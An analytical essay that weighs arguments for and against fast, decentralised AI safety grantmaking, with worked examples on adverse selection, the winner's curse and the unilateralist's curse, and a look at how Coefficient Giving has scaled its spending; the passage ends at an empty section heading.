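Manifund's staff, Oliver Habryka and Zvi Mowshowitz want many more people to be able to fund an AI safety project on their own judgement. Manifund does this mainly through regrantors and Habryka through the S-process, but their arguments overlap. They rest on five claims:

1. People scattered across the field know about good small projects that a foundation would miss.
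2. A part-time expert's best few grants can do more good than the last grants a full-time grantmaker makes.
3. Giving budgets to more people is easier than making a foundation bigger.
4. A few great successes produce most of the good, so refusing an odd project can cost more than funding a failure.
5. Some projects start only if they get money early.

They add that separate grantmakers make different mistakes, so a project that one of them wrongly refuses can try another.

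### What a mentor knows

Manifund argues that contacts, location and expertise limit what any one grantmaker can see. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) advises donors to give where they have local knowledge, partly to avoid adverse selection, in which a funder tends to be left with the applicants that better-informed funders have refused. If a project looks good to everyone but still needs money, a donor should wonder what other funders noticed, unless the donor knows those funders have never heard of it.

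*What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson 2025) gives the example of Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Jesse Hoogland before funding the work that became Timaeus. Hubinger had learned things as a mentor that no other donor knew, though any of them could find out that he was an expert.

Such knowledge almost certainly exists, but Hubinger could have shared his by writing Hoogland a reference, and the FTX Future Fund let some people recommend grants without giving them budgets. A budget helps only if information gets lost between the person who knows the researcher and the person who decides on the grant. That seems likely, because references are nearly always positive and require no sacrifice from the referee. A regrantor who spends half her budget on one researcher gives up other grants to do it, so her enthusiasm is easier to believe.

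Local knowledge also favours people the grantmaker already knows. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Mowshowitz (2024) writes that he was most confident when someone he trusted was on the project or vouched for it, or when he could verify an impressive achievement. He admits that this disadvantaged outsiders and that he probably didn't correct for it enough.

When Manifund launched its programme in 2023, a reader objected that regrantors with similar contacts would find similar projects. Austin Chen agreed that the first group of regrantors was heavily centred on the US and the San Francisco Bay Area. One regrantor replied that living in Latin America had basically no effect on what they funded. Spreading budgets around the world therefore won't help much if regrantors all hear about projects from the same friends. Manifund gives examples of good projects that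 only a few people know about, but no count of how many exist.

### The first $100,000 against the last

Donors often ask Manifund why they should trust part-time grantmakers when full-time ones exist. Manifund replies that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k".

Suppose a full-time grantmaker gives away $10 million a year. The first dollar does 10 units of good, and the value per dollar falls steadily to 2 units by the last. A part-time regrantor is worse at finding projects, so her first dollar does 5 units of good, and the value per dollar falls by 2 units with every $100,000 she gives.

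| Who gives the $100,000 | Good done per dollar | Total good |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full-time grantmaker, first $100,000 | 10 falling to 9.92 | 996,000 |
| Full-time grantmaker, last $100,000 | 2.08 falling to 2 | 204,000 |
| Regrantor, first $100,000 | 5 falling to 3 | 400,000 |
| Regrantor, second $100,000 | 3 falling to 1 | 200,000 |

The full-time grantmaker is much better at the job, but has already made those excellent first grants. A donor with another $100,000 would get slightly less than 2 units of good per dollar from the full-time grantmaker and an average of 4 from the regrantor. Once the regrantor's budget reaches $150,000, her next dollar also does only 2 units of good, and the donor would do better to look for a second regrantor than to give her more. The argument therefore supports giving many regrantors small budgets, but not giving one regrantor millions.

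The result also depends on her skill. If each of her dollars did half as much good, her first $100,000 would do 200,000 units of good, slightly less than the full-time grantmaker's last $100,000. The calculation also assumes that the full-time grantmaker wouldn't have funded her projects anyway, and that the second regrantor finds different ones. The estimate of 5 units also has to be accurate, since a regrantor who overrates her friends' work would draw the same curve.

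Some of Manifund's regrants don't fit these assumptions. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that already had significant funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson lists this among three regrants that suited the programme badly. Chen, commenting in the same review, noticed that the three tended to be large grants from one extremely busy regrantor to an established organisation. He saw little reason to use regranting for organisations that large funders already knew, though he didn't think the grants were bad.

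In a 2026 conversation that Chen published, Habryka makes the stronger claim that specialising makes grantmakers worse at the job. He shares Caleb Parikh's worry that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the field. He thinks Coefficient Giving did well when its grantmakers also published their own ideas, and says they have stopped. If he is right, regrantors might start out better at grantmaking than professionals, as well as having fewer grants to make. Manifund, however, accepts that grantmaking may improve with practice. Only a comparison of regrantors' and professionals' grants could settle this, and neither Habryka nor Manifund offers one.

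### More budgets or more hours

Foundations find it hard to hire grantmakers partly because the best candidates are often researchers whose own work would suffer if they left. Manifund argues that regranting avoids this problem because experts keep their jobs and watch for grant opportunities while they work.

Having many grantmakers also requires less trust in any one person. Habryka told Chen that a rich donor who sets up a foundation has to trust someone with most of a fortune, and so often chooses an old friend. Choosing someone to trust with $100,000 is easier, and a bad choice costs at most that amount unless the grants do harm.

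But a person with a budget may not have time to use it. Many of the Future Fund's regrantors were slow to make any grants. A few weeks after Manifund gave out its first budgets, Chen commented on its launch post that grants were coming more slowly than expected. Mowshowitz, also a Manifund regrantor, warned potential donors in his 2025 guide that he was "swamped for time" and would probably rely on what he already knew.

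Manifund's larger plan for 2026 would have 35 regrantors, each asked to work five hours a month. Together they would work 175 hours a month, about as much as one full-time employee. The plan can therefore add a lot of knowledge about people and projects, but very little time to investigate them. That is enough time when a regrantor has already worked with the applicant for a year, but not when 200 strangers apply. So regranting is easier to expand than a foundation only for projects that someone already understands.

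### How many failures a success can pay for

Suppose a funder makes $50,000 grants to odd projects. Most achieve nothing, but a success is worth $2 million to the funder. Refusing a project that would have succeeded loses $1.95 million, while funding a failure loses $50,000, so the funder breaks even with 39 failures for each success.

Mowshowitz thinks funders in this field take too few risks of this kind. In his account of the 2024 round, he writes that organisations must keep justifying their existence when they ask for more money and gain little extra from an enormous success, so they learn to prefer modest projects with results they can show. Manifund expects a person who decides alone, and answers for the result, to make more speculative grants than a committee would. Under the Long-Term Future Fund's averaged scores, for example, lukewarm managers could outweigh an enthusiast.

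The argument is sound within limits, but it doesn't justify a lower standard for grants. In this example, odd projects are worth funding if more than one in 40 succeeds. Twenty grants cost $1 million and return an average of $2 million if one in 20 succeeds, but only $400,000 if one in 100 does. The argument also doesn't require independent grantmakers, because a foundation could let each staff member approve a few grants that colleagues dislike. And it assumes that a failed project loses only the money, which is wrong for a project that could do serious harm.

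Rare successes also complicate Manifund's plan to give larger budgets to people who choose well. The more the results depend on a few successes, the longer it takes to identify those people. A good regrantor whose grants succeed one time in 20 has a 36% chance of making 20 grants without a success, while a poor one whose grants succeed one time in 100 has an 18% chance of at least one success in 20 grants. A donor who rewards successes will therefore sometimes promote the poor regrantor and drop the good one.

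Whether successes dominate in AI safety is an empirical question. Manifund believes they do, largely because of the Timaeus grant, but one very successful grant could also be luck.

### What early money buys

Some projects almost certainly need early money to start, but that would be true even if only three did. Donors need to know how many do, and how much later the others would have started without it.

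Even Manifund's favourite example, Timaeus, is about timing. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway, but that Manifund helped it start several months sooner. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) in effect argues that a few months matter a lot. It cites *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead when it fully automates its AI research. If that forecast is right, a safety project that would otherwise be too late could be ready in time if it started three months earlier.

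That argument works only if the head start lasts. A project that starts three months late may catch up if it later receives millions of dollars, or a shortage of good researchers may have been holding it back all along. The argument is stronger for work that can't be sped up later, such as an experiment that has to run for a year.

A first grant can also attract other funders. In 2024 Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 to $17,000 to update a survey of AI safety research. Two regrantors quickly gave him $9,000, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after a staff member read about the project in a Manifund post. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting?* presents this as a benefit of regranting. But the post seems to have mattered at least as much as the grant, and Manifund could have written about the project without funding it.

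Startup investors have a reason to invest early because shares are usually cheaper then. Donors get nothing comparable, which encourages donor-chicken, where each donor waits for others to fund a project. Manifund would like later funders to reward whoever backed an excellent project first, without requiring them to join a particular scheme.

### Somewhere else to apply

A single foundation tends to repeat its mistakes. A foundation that misunderstands a kind of research will probably refuse everyone who works on it. Sometimes a foundation can't fund a project it likes. Manifund says Open Philanthropy has passed over opportunities because of the risk to its reputation. SaferAI, a French group that works on AI risk management, couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money, according to Adam Gleave, the regrantor who gave SaferAI $100,000. Another regrantor, Joel Becker, thought philanthropists avoided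 the newsletter ChinaTalk partly because they lacked expertise on China and partly for political reasons.

Funders also turn down good projects for reasons that have little to do with merit. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications. It rejected some ideas it considered great because it couldn't assess them in enough depth, had complicated conflicts of interest or didn't have enough money. Another funder might have had the expertise to assess them, no conflicts of interest or more money.

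If a good project has a 30% chance of being funded by any one grantmaker, and five judge it independently, it has an 83% chance of getting money from at least one. If all five copy the same expert, the chance is still 30%. Independent decisions also make bad projects more likely to be funded. A project with a 5% chance at each funder has a 23% chance with five. Mowshowitz discussed this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, his account of the 2021 round. He still thought that people in general are too reluctant to let others act.

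The benefit depends on independence, and having many grantmakers doesn't guarantee it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators decide separately, but one management team sets their rules. Habryka told Chen that in 2026 the fund blocked speculation grants to every advocacy organisation, after about 25 of them had been led to expect money. He guessed that this delayed $3 million to $10 million, and said it finally pushed him to build his own platform, Lightcone Commons. Funders and evaluators there can't block one another's grants, though the platform's own nonprofit and company can refuse to handle a payment.

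### Why new donors might play safe

Most of the people about to get rich from AI shares are busy, and few are experts on charities. They also have a social reason to avoid grantmaking, because someone known to be giving away millions can no longer be sure whether a friend is making conversation or raising money. According to Mowshowitz, Jaan Tallinn created the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely so he could truthfully say that he didn't make the decisions.

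So the new donors will probably hire advisers or give to large funds. An adviser has to keep the client's confidence, which is a reason to avoid recommending unknown researchers. A failed grant is embarrassing, but nobody notices when an adviser never mentions a great project. Mowshowitz expects much of the money to go to cautious, bureaucratic organisations that all make the same mistakes. Habryka told Chen that Longview, which advises large donors, has to choose grants that look credible, and that this often excludes most of the possible impact.

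One of Longview's own funds, the Emerging Challenges Fund, does select for this openly. Longview says a project needs a "legible theory of change" to get money from it, meaning a public explanation of how the project will do good that appeals to a wide range of donors. That rule is reasonable for a fund with 2,000 donors who can't investigate for themselves, but it would exclude the researcher with the $50,000 request if the best evidence for her was a former supervisor's opinion.

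The S-process has had the same problem. Mowshowitz complained after the 2021 round that it rewarded applicants who asked for a lot of money, told a familiar story about their impact and knew the right people. When he returned in 2024, many applicants were doing much of this. He marked down inflated requests and deliberately favoured organisations that other funders would find hard to understand. He also put less value on large grants to METR, because it already had a strong enough reputation to raise money elsewhere.

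Habryka and Mowshowitz also warn new donors about grifters, but that warning is hard to reconcile with advice to fund projects that look strange. A donor who can't tell an unusual researcher from a confident fraud has good reason to prefer projects with public evidence. Habryka and Mowshowitz suggest relying on someone who can tell the difference, but the donor then has to judge that person instead. Lightcone Commons tries to make that judgment easier by letting funders read evaluators' arguments, watch their debates and see where the money would go before committing any.

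## The case that fast money lowers the bar

Critics argue that fast funders attract applicants whom better-informed funders have refused, give each weak project too many chances to win somebody over, and rely on part-time evaluators who lack the time and institutional memory to check the work. A scheme could solve one of these problems without solving the other two.

### Applicants whom another funder refused

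Adverse selection can halve a fund's success rate even if its staff are as good as anyone else's. Suppose 100 people apply to an established fund, and 20 of them have good projects. The fund accepts 15 of the good projects and 8 of the 80 weak ones, so about two-thirds of its grants go to good projects. The 77 rejected applicants then apply to a new fund that judges equally well. Only five of them have good projects, and the new fund accepts about four of these and seven of the 72 weak ones, so only about a third of its grants go to good projects.

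The new fund will do worse still if it knows less about the applicants than the first one did. Linch Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund collected such cases in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), changing some details to hide the applicants' identities. One academic wanted money for research that the application called new. Nobody at the fund knew the field, so Zhang asked a respected scientist in a neighbouring one, who said many people there already worked on it. Another applicant sounded smart and had a promising plan, but had produced nothing with an earlier grant and hadn't explained why. In a third case, another funder told Zhang of serious doubts about the project leader's competence, in a field where mistakes could be dangerous.

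A regrantor who read only the proposals would not have known any of this. Other grantmakers or private donors later funded many of the projects on Zhang's list.

One case is directly about speed. Several donors told another manager at the fund that they had funded projects they were confident the fund would support, because they could pay sooner. The manager looked into these grants and found that the fund had already rejected some of the projects. The manager also doubted that some of the others would have met the fund's bar.

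Zhang chose the cases partly because they were interesting or involved possible harm, so they don't show how often this happens. One of them also favours the faster funder. Zhang began to investigate some minor worries about an applicant, then learned that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. None of the worries came true.

Some of the refused projects are good. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors to support good projects that it has its own reasons not to fund. Austin Chen replied to Zhang that his company, Manifold Markets, had looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for money, and that the startup investor Y Combinator had turned it down. A new funder usually can't tell why a project was refused, or whether anyone else has looked at it.

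A fast funder could ask other funders about an applicant. By 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had compared notes fairly regularly for about a year, though data protection and sensitive information kept them from doing so for most applications. Manifund had by then checked two of its roughly 20 grants with other funds. A member of its team explained that a funder with fixed rounds can send out 40 names at once, while a funder that decides all year has to interrupt somebody for every name and wait for the slowest reply. The same person thought checks were worth the trouble for grants above about $50,000, which leaves out most regrants.

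One reader objected to all private checks, arguing that faked data deserves a public statement, but that one scientist's opinion of a proposal shouldn't pass quietly from funder to funder until everyone has refused the same person. Zhang partly agreed, but thought that an applicant who presents familiar work as new has a problem of character that other funders should hear about. What the funders share probably matters more. A funder can make a better decision if it learns that an applicant produced nothing with the last grant, but if it learns only that another funder refused the applicant, it may just copy that funder's mistake.

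Manifund relies more on publishing proposals and grants so that anyone can comment to correct mistakes. This should work well for checking a claim that a research idea is new, since any specialist can correct it. It works badly for suspicions about a person, because most people who have heard that an applicant broke a contract won't say so publicly under the applicant's own funding request.

### Twelve chances of a yes

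If any one person can approve a grant, whoever likes the project most decides whether it gets funded, and that person has probably overestimated it. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item wins it and pays too much.

Suppose each project has a true value that nobody can observe. Every evaluator's estimate differs from this value by a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of it. An evaluator approves any project she estimates at 1.5 or more.

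| True value of the project | One evaluator approves | At least one of three approves | At least one of twelve approves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6.7% | 19% | 56% |
| 1 | 31% | 67% | 99% |
| 2 | 69% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A single evaluator refuses a worthless project 93.3% of the time. All twelve refuse it only 44% of the time (0.933^12), so it gets money 56% of the time. The column for three evaluators is closer to the S-process in 2026, when each application got about three full evaluations.

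The same rule also helps good projects get funded. A project worth 2 clears the bar, but a single evaluator would still refuse it almost a third of the time, while twelve evaluators would almost never all refuse it. A project worth 1 falls short of the bar but does some good, and its chance of being funded rises from 31% with one evaluator to 99% with twelve.

Whether rescuing good projects justifies the grants made by mistake depends on the mix of applicants and the amount of money available. Suppose that of 100 applications for grants of equal size, 80 are worth 0, 15 are worth 1 and 5 are worth 2.

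| Rule | Grants made | Average value of a grant |
|---|---:|---:|
| One evaluator, bar of 1.5, enough money for every approval | 13 | 0.86 |
| Any one of twelve, bar of 1.5, enough money for every approval | 65 | 0.38 |
| Highest single estimate from twelve, money for 13 grants | 13 | 1.15 |
| Highest average estimate from twelve, money for 13 grants | 13 | 1.37 |

With plenty of money, twelve evaluators make five times as many grants as one, and the extra 52 grants are worth only about 0.26 each. The average grant therefore does less than half as much good, even though every evaluator still applies the bar of 1.5.

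With money for only 13 grants, the twelve evaluators do better than one working alone. They have to compete for the budget, so a project now needs at least one of them to estimate it at about 2.75 to get funded. Averaging their estimates works even better in this example, but only because all twelve are equally well informed. If one evaluator has mentored the applicant for a year and the others have skimmed the proposal, the average mostly reflects the estimates of those who skimmed it.

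The winner's curse therefore gets worse as money becomes plentiful. In the 2025 cycle, Manifund's regrantors spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget, which suggests that most of them had to choose between projects. If donors at AI companies multiply such budgets faster than good projects appear, regrantors will need to raise their bar to keep the quality of grants the same. But a regrantor with money left over has little reason to raise it.

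The calculation also assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent. If all twelve copy one expert, every project has the same chance as it would with a single evaluator. If half the variance of each error comes from something all twelve share, the worthless project gets funded about 33% of the time and the project worth 1 about 79% of the time. Evaluators in a small field read the same essays and know the same people, so this last case is probably the realistic one. It weakens the critics' argument and the argument for many grantmakers by similar amounts.

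Some schemes already limit the influence of the most enthusiastic evaluator. The Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' scores, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators debate before they finalize their curves, although only about a tenth of its 2025 money was allocated by their average opinion. The funder also makes the final decision in the S-process. Oliver Habryka told Chen that a funder who had planned to give $2 million can read the evaluators' reasoning and cut the sum to $200,000.

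Habryka also thinks evaluators should keep to fields they know. That would help a great deal in the example. If three specialists make errors half as large, the chance that at least one of them approves is only 0.4% for the worthless project and more than 99% for the project worth 2.

### When the project does harm

The discussion so far has assumed that a bad grant wastes only money. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied a worse case, in which several well-meaning people can each start something that affects everybody. For example, one scientist can publish a dangerous discovery that all of her colleagues want to keep secret. The paper's model is like the one above, except that each person acts whenever her estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and errors have a standard deviation of 1, there is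 about a 50% chance that at least one of four people will act.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can't consult one another should each require a higher estimated value before acting. If true values and the errors in estimating them both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. The same reasoning applies to a regrantor. If she is the only one willing to fund a proposal, everyone else who considered it decided against it, and she should ask whether knowing that would change her mind. People who can consult one another do better to pool their information or vote.

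Small budgets do little to limit the harm a bad grant can cause. A regrantor with $20,000 can't waste more than that, but she could fund someone who handles dangerous information carelessly, and the harm might have nothing to do with the size of the grant. One of Zhang's cases had endorsements from people in the field, but the managers couldn't see how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable.

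Chen accepts that harm is possible but doubts that it should weigh heavily. He compares two imaginary sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do almost nothing, so funding them all gains 600 units. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, so funding them all loses 1,000 units. Careful filtering matters much more in the second set, even though it has more successes and fewer harmful projects. The importance of filtering therefore depends almost entirely on how bad the worst projects are. Chen suspects that the best projects are much better than the worst ones are bad, but he offers no data for this.

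Other safeguards may also catch a bad project later. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. She should pass it on, because later tests exist to find side effects. Similarly, a weak research project has to convince another funder once its first grant runs out. But Armstrong thinks the curse still matters where no such later checks exist, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he counts future AI as all three.

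*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that fear of punishment, group loyalty and conformity already make people hold back too much, so a general rule against acting alone would mostly stop useful dissent. The essay cites Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and the admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history may not support their rule. It recommends arguing about specific harms instead.

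That is good advice for a grantmaker who can name a specific harm. The historical examples are less helpful. As one reader noted, the model assumes that everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about the facts, which was not true of Tubman and the slaveholders. The assumption fits a few dozen AI safety grantmakers much better. If eleven of them think a project is dangerous, they probably don't have a hidden interest in stopping it.

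### Who remembers the grantee

The most common reason for refusal on Zhang's list may be that the fund had given the applicant a grant before and found the results mediocre. A funder can refuse for that reason only if someone remembers the earlier grant and checked its results.

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (2026), an essay that Zach Stein-Perlman cites in his criticism of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, argues that foundations are better at influencing the organisations they fund. A foundation can make one employee responsible for an organisation for years, and that employee can advise it and make funding conditional on changes. An evaluator who serves for a few months can only say what she would like, and the organisation has little reason to listen because it doesn't know whether she will have any influence next year.

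A temporary evaluator also can't easily decide that a project should exist and then look for someone to run it. One commenter had tried this in reprogenetics (technologies for influencing the genes of future children). Each grant took at least days of work, and more often weeks or months, and all of that work could be wasted if no donor had set money aside for the topic.

Another commenter corrected the essay's claim that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has no institutional knowledge. Three to six of its six to twelve evaluators typically return each year, and its paid staff and the 30 to 40 Speculators who look at applications first stay on between rounds. The fund therefore keeps a good deal of knowledge about its applicants. But nobody there has the job of following a particular applicant, and in 2026 its evaluators were short of time even for the current proposals.

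Habryka replied that foundations have a different weakness. Their staff share a reputation, so they have a reason to present a united front to the donor rather than expose each other's mistakes. Independent evaluators can criticise one another openly. This should catch bad reasoning, but it won't help when none of them knows a relevant fact, for example that last year's grant produced nothing. Habryka believes a system like his can keep such knowledge much better than Coefficient Giving, though he calls this "pretty unproven".

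Regranting is harder to classify. Regrantors gain valuable knowledge as mentors, but that knowledge is lost when they leave. When Manifund launched its programme, a former Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker suggested hiring someone to gather information for all the regrantors and follow up with grantees, because much of the value comes from funding relationships that last three to ten years or more. Chen was open to the idea but wondered what the regrantors would have left to do.

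Some of the regrantors were also new to grantmaking. Manifund gave one of its staff a $50,000 budget, partly so she could test the website as a user. She agreed with a critic that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker, but argued that the money would otherwise have sat in a bank account. Manifund said it might even favour people without much experience, since senior grantmakers could probably find money for their ideas elsewhere.

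Thin review also makes the winner's curse worse. If hurried or inexperienced evaluators make errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, each approves the worthless project 16% of the time, and at least one of twelve approves it 87% of the time.

A funder could make up for some of this by studying its old grants. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* presents six early successes, all from the top eight in a ranking of past regrants that Manifund asked Claude to produce, and argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value. That could be true of the programme as a whole, but a critic who thinks the bar is too low is asking about the grants that were only just approved, and a list of the best ones doesn't show how those turned out.

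### A lower bar or a different one

When a fast funder supports a project that a foundation refused, it may have a lower bar, meaning it accepts less good per dollar, or a different bar, meaning it judges the good differently. The Long-Term Future Fund lowered its bar from its 2023 peak. Its managers kept the same scoring system but accepted lower scores.

Supporters of regranting mostly describe its bar as different rather than lower. Manifund thinks many of its best regrants pay for things like travel, career changes and independent research, where the recipient isn't a registered charity. A foundation may turn such people down because of the paperwork, or never hear of them, and neither is much evidence about the quality of their work.

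Fast money may sometimes keep the bar the same. The FTX Future Fund's staff said they would happily have made about 80% of the regrants, by value, themselves. If they were right, most of the money went to projects that met their own bar. They didn't say how far the other 20% fell short.

Using a different standard for grants can also lower the bar in practice. Manifund advises regrantors to "fund people, not projects", as startup investors often do. A regrantor who knows the person well may judge better that way than by reading a plan, but one who doesn't has stopped evaluating the plan without adding another test.

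One way to tell whether a fast funder has a lower bar than the foundation or a different one is to look at what it turns down. A funder with a lower bar would support everything the foundation supports and more, while one with a different bar would refuse some of the foundation's favourites. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results look more like a case of different bars, at least between its own groups of evaluators. The Freedom Track put far more money into PIBBSS than into SecureDNA, and the Main Track did the opposite. This is harder to check for regrantors, because Manifund publishes the grants they make but has no comparable list of the projects they considered and refused.

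## The case that reviewing time is not the main limit

Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, thinks insight is scarcer than reviewing time. EA Funds thinks the shortage is of new organisations and their founders. Both views challenge the assumption that reviewing is the hard part of spending money well. Supporters of fast funders share that assumption when they ask for more people to judge applications, and so do critics when they ask for more careful judgement. Coefficient Giving's recent growth suggests another reason to doubt the assumption, since a large professional team can now move so much money that small funds hardly affect the total.

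### What extra hours can't buy

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, Parikh is less interested in adding "evaluator hours" than in making the field better at noticing important considerations that most people underrate and acting on them decisively.

Suppose ten evaluators have 50 hours each, and all believe that a certain kind of research is a dead end. With 100 hours each, they would rank the other projects more accurately but still give that research nothing. One person who works in the area and knows why they are wrong could change their decisions more than the extra 500 hours would.

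Parikh doubts that full-time grantmakers will often be that person, because few of them know an area well enough to back ideas that other people look down on. They also struggle to change direction quickly, because they have made commitments to people in the field and have to seek out information that someone running a project can't avoid.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by a Coefficient grantmaker, takes nearly the opposite view of experience. It argues that Coefficient's staff have learned from the results of hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and from private information that grantees share only with funders. It is still unclear whether a researcher who knows one project in detail chooses better grants than a grantmaker who sees hundreds in less detail, and neither side has compared the results.

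Parikh accepts that dedicated staff help a lot in processing small grants. Reviewing time also mattered at the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026, when evaluators couldn't read the applications properly. His claim is more convincing for the next billion dollars than for a $50,000 grant, because a researcher can't get that grant until somebody has time to read her proposal.

### Too few organisations to take the money

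EA Funds built the Transformative AI Fund around what it calls absorptive capacity, the amount of money a field can put to use. Organisations put money to use by hiring people and running projects, and EA Funds thinks AI safety has too few organisations. The field has many courses and fellowships for training people, but much less support for starting an organisation.

The argument depends on a large amount of money arriving. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) gets its lower forecast of $37 billion a year by taking 10% of three sums: about $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, $90 billion that Anthropic's founders have pledged and $60 billion for Anthropic's employees. By Ransohoff's figures, $50 billion a year would pay for 5,000 organisations the size of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. If the donors can't find enough projects they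 like, Ransohoff expects them to leave the money unspent.

EA Funds argues that more people would try to found something if they could depend on a first grant. It wants to make these grants before the money arrives because new organisations need time to grow. It points to global health, where Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, partly to create opportunities for future donors.

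The plan needs either many first grants or a few organisations that grow very large. Suppose one in 20 pilots funded with a $25,000 grant grows into an organisation that can spend $2 million a year. A $4 million fund could pay for 160 pilots and produce eight such organisations, which could spend $16 million a year in total. To reach $1 billion a year, funders would need 500 such organisations, and therefore 10,000 pilots costing $250 million. They could afford that, but they might not find 10,000 people worth funding.

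EA Funds gives no estimate of how many extra founders a dependable grant would produce. In *The Bridge*, a page about a planned grant programme, BlueDot Impact says the field's biggest bottleneck is getting the right people to commit fully, rather than ideas or funding. That fits EA Funds' argument better than Parikh's, since Parikh thinks the field is missing important ideas.

The money may also fail to arrive. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported Claude's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher, if anything. Chen suspects that existing funders such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI too. A crash could therefore leave many young organisations competing for less money than the field has now.

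### How Coefficient reached $1 billion a year

Coefficient Giving has already shown that it can spend much more. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

Part of the change is that Coefficient has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In one case, it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. This is closer to how regrantors work than to the months-long process that made people want regrantors.

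Coefficient also makes larger grants than it used to. More than half of all its grants over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks were made in 2026. The largest for AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that does mathematically rigorous research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

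Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If Coefficient counts all three grants in full this year, they make up about 30% of the $1 billion.

Large grants take less reviewing time per dollar. The recruitment post estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would direct more than $30 million in the first year. Doing that in grants of $50,000 would mean making more than 600 of them, with about three hours for each even if every applicant succeeded. So a big team can spend $1 billion a year and still have no time to review a small grant to a single researcher.

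In September Coefficient Giving also launched a call for founders. Its *Project Tailwind* describes top talent as the bottleneck and promises a network of talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. The smallest grants are $200,000 to $2 million, for developing an idea over 9 to 18 months, and the largest can exceed $200 million. Founders can ask for more money after three months if the idea is going well. Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that the funder automatically filters out proposals that seem AI-generated or unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, and doesn't expect to answer everyone.

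### Which staff are scarce?

Coefficient still thinks it has too few grantmakers. In the same September post, it says staff time is the main limit on its impact. In the May recruitment post, it argued that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, tens of millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and has sometimes evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. He named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million. The fund's temporary evaluators move millions to groups like these after a month or two of work. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if choosing grants is so hard, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

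A Coefficient grantmaker gave four reasons why a good organisation might still need money:

- It wants other funders, and money from outside Coefficient is scarcer.
- It could use more money, but the extra work would fall below Coefficient's bar.
- Its needs have grown since its last grant, and Coefficient can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
- It is in the queue for a renewal or a larger grant, and nobody has time to investigate it soon.

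Only the last two reasons come from a shortage of reviewing time. The other two would remain even if Coefficient doubled its staff, and they are good reasons to have other funders. One reader suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to which applicant, so that the fund's evaluators would know whether they were filling a gap or funding work Coefficient had judged not good enough.

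The grantmaker also said that most of the new staff's time, at least on one team, would probably go into identifying what the field lacks and finding a founder to build it. This takes far more time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient closed one of its open calls to free up time for it. The staff shortage is real, but much of it comes from finding founders, which supports EA Funds' view that founders are scarce.

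EA Funds and Coefficient disagree about how to find people and projects worth funding. EA Funds expects a meaningful share of its best grants to be for projects it wouldn't have known to ask for. Coefficient turned to headhunting because applications had left critical gaps unfilled. Both can be right, since an open call can attract unexpected projects but no proposals for a particular piece of work that is needed. A small grant also lets a funder see how someone works before offering them millions, which an interview can't do.

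### Handing small grants to BlueDot

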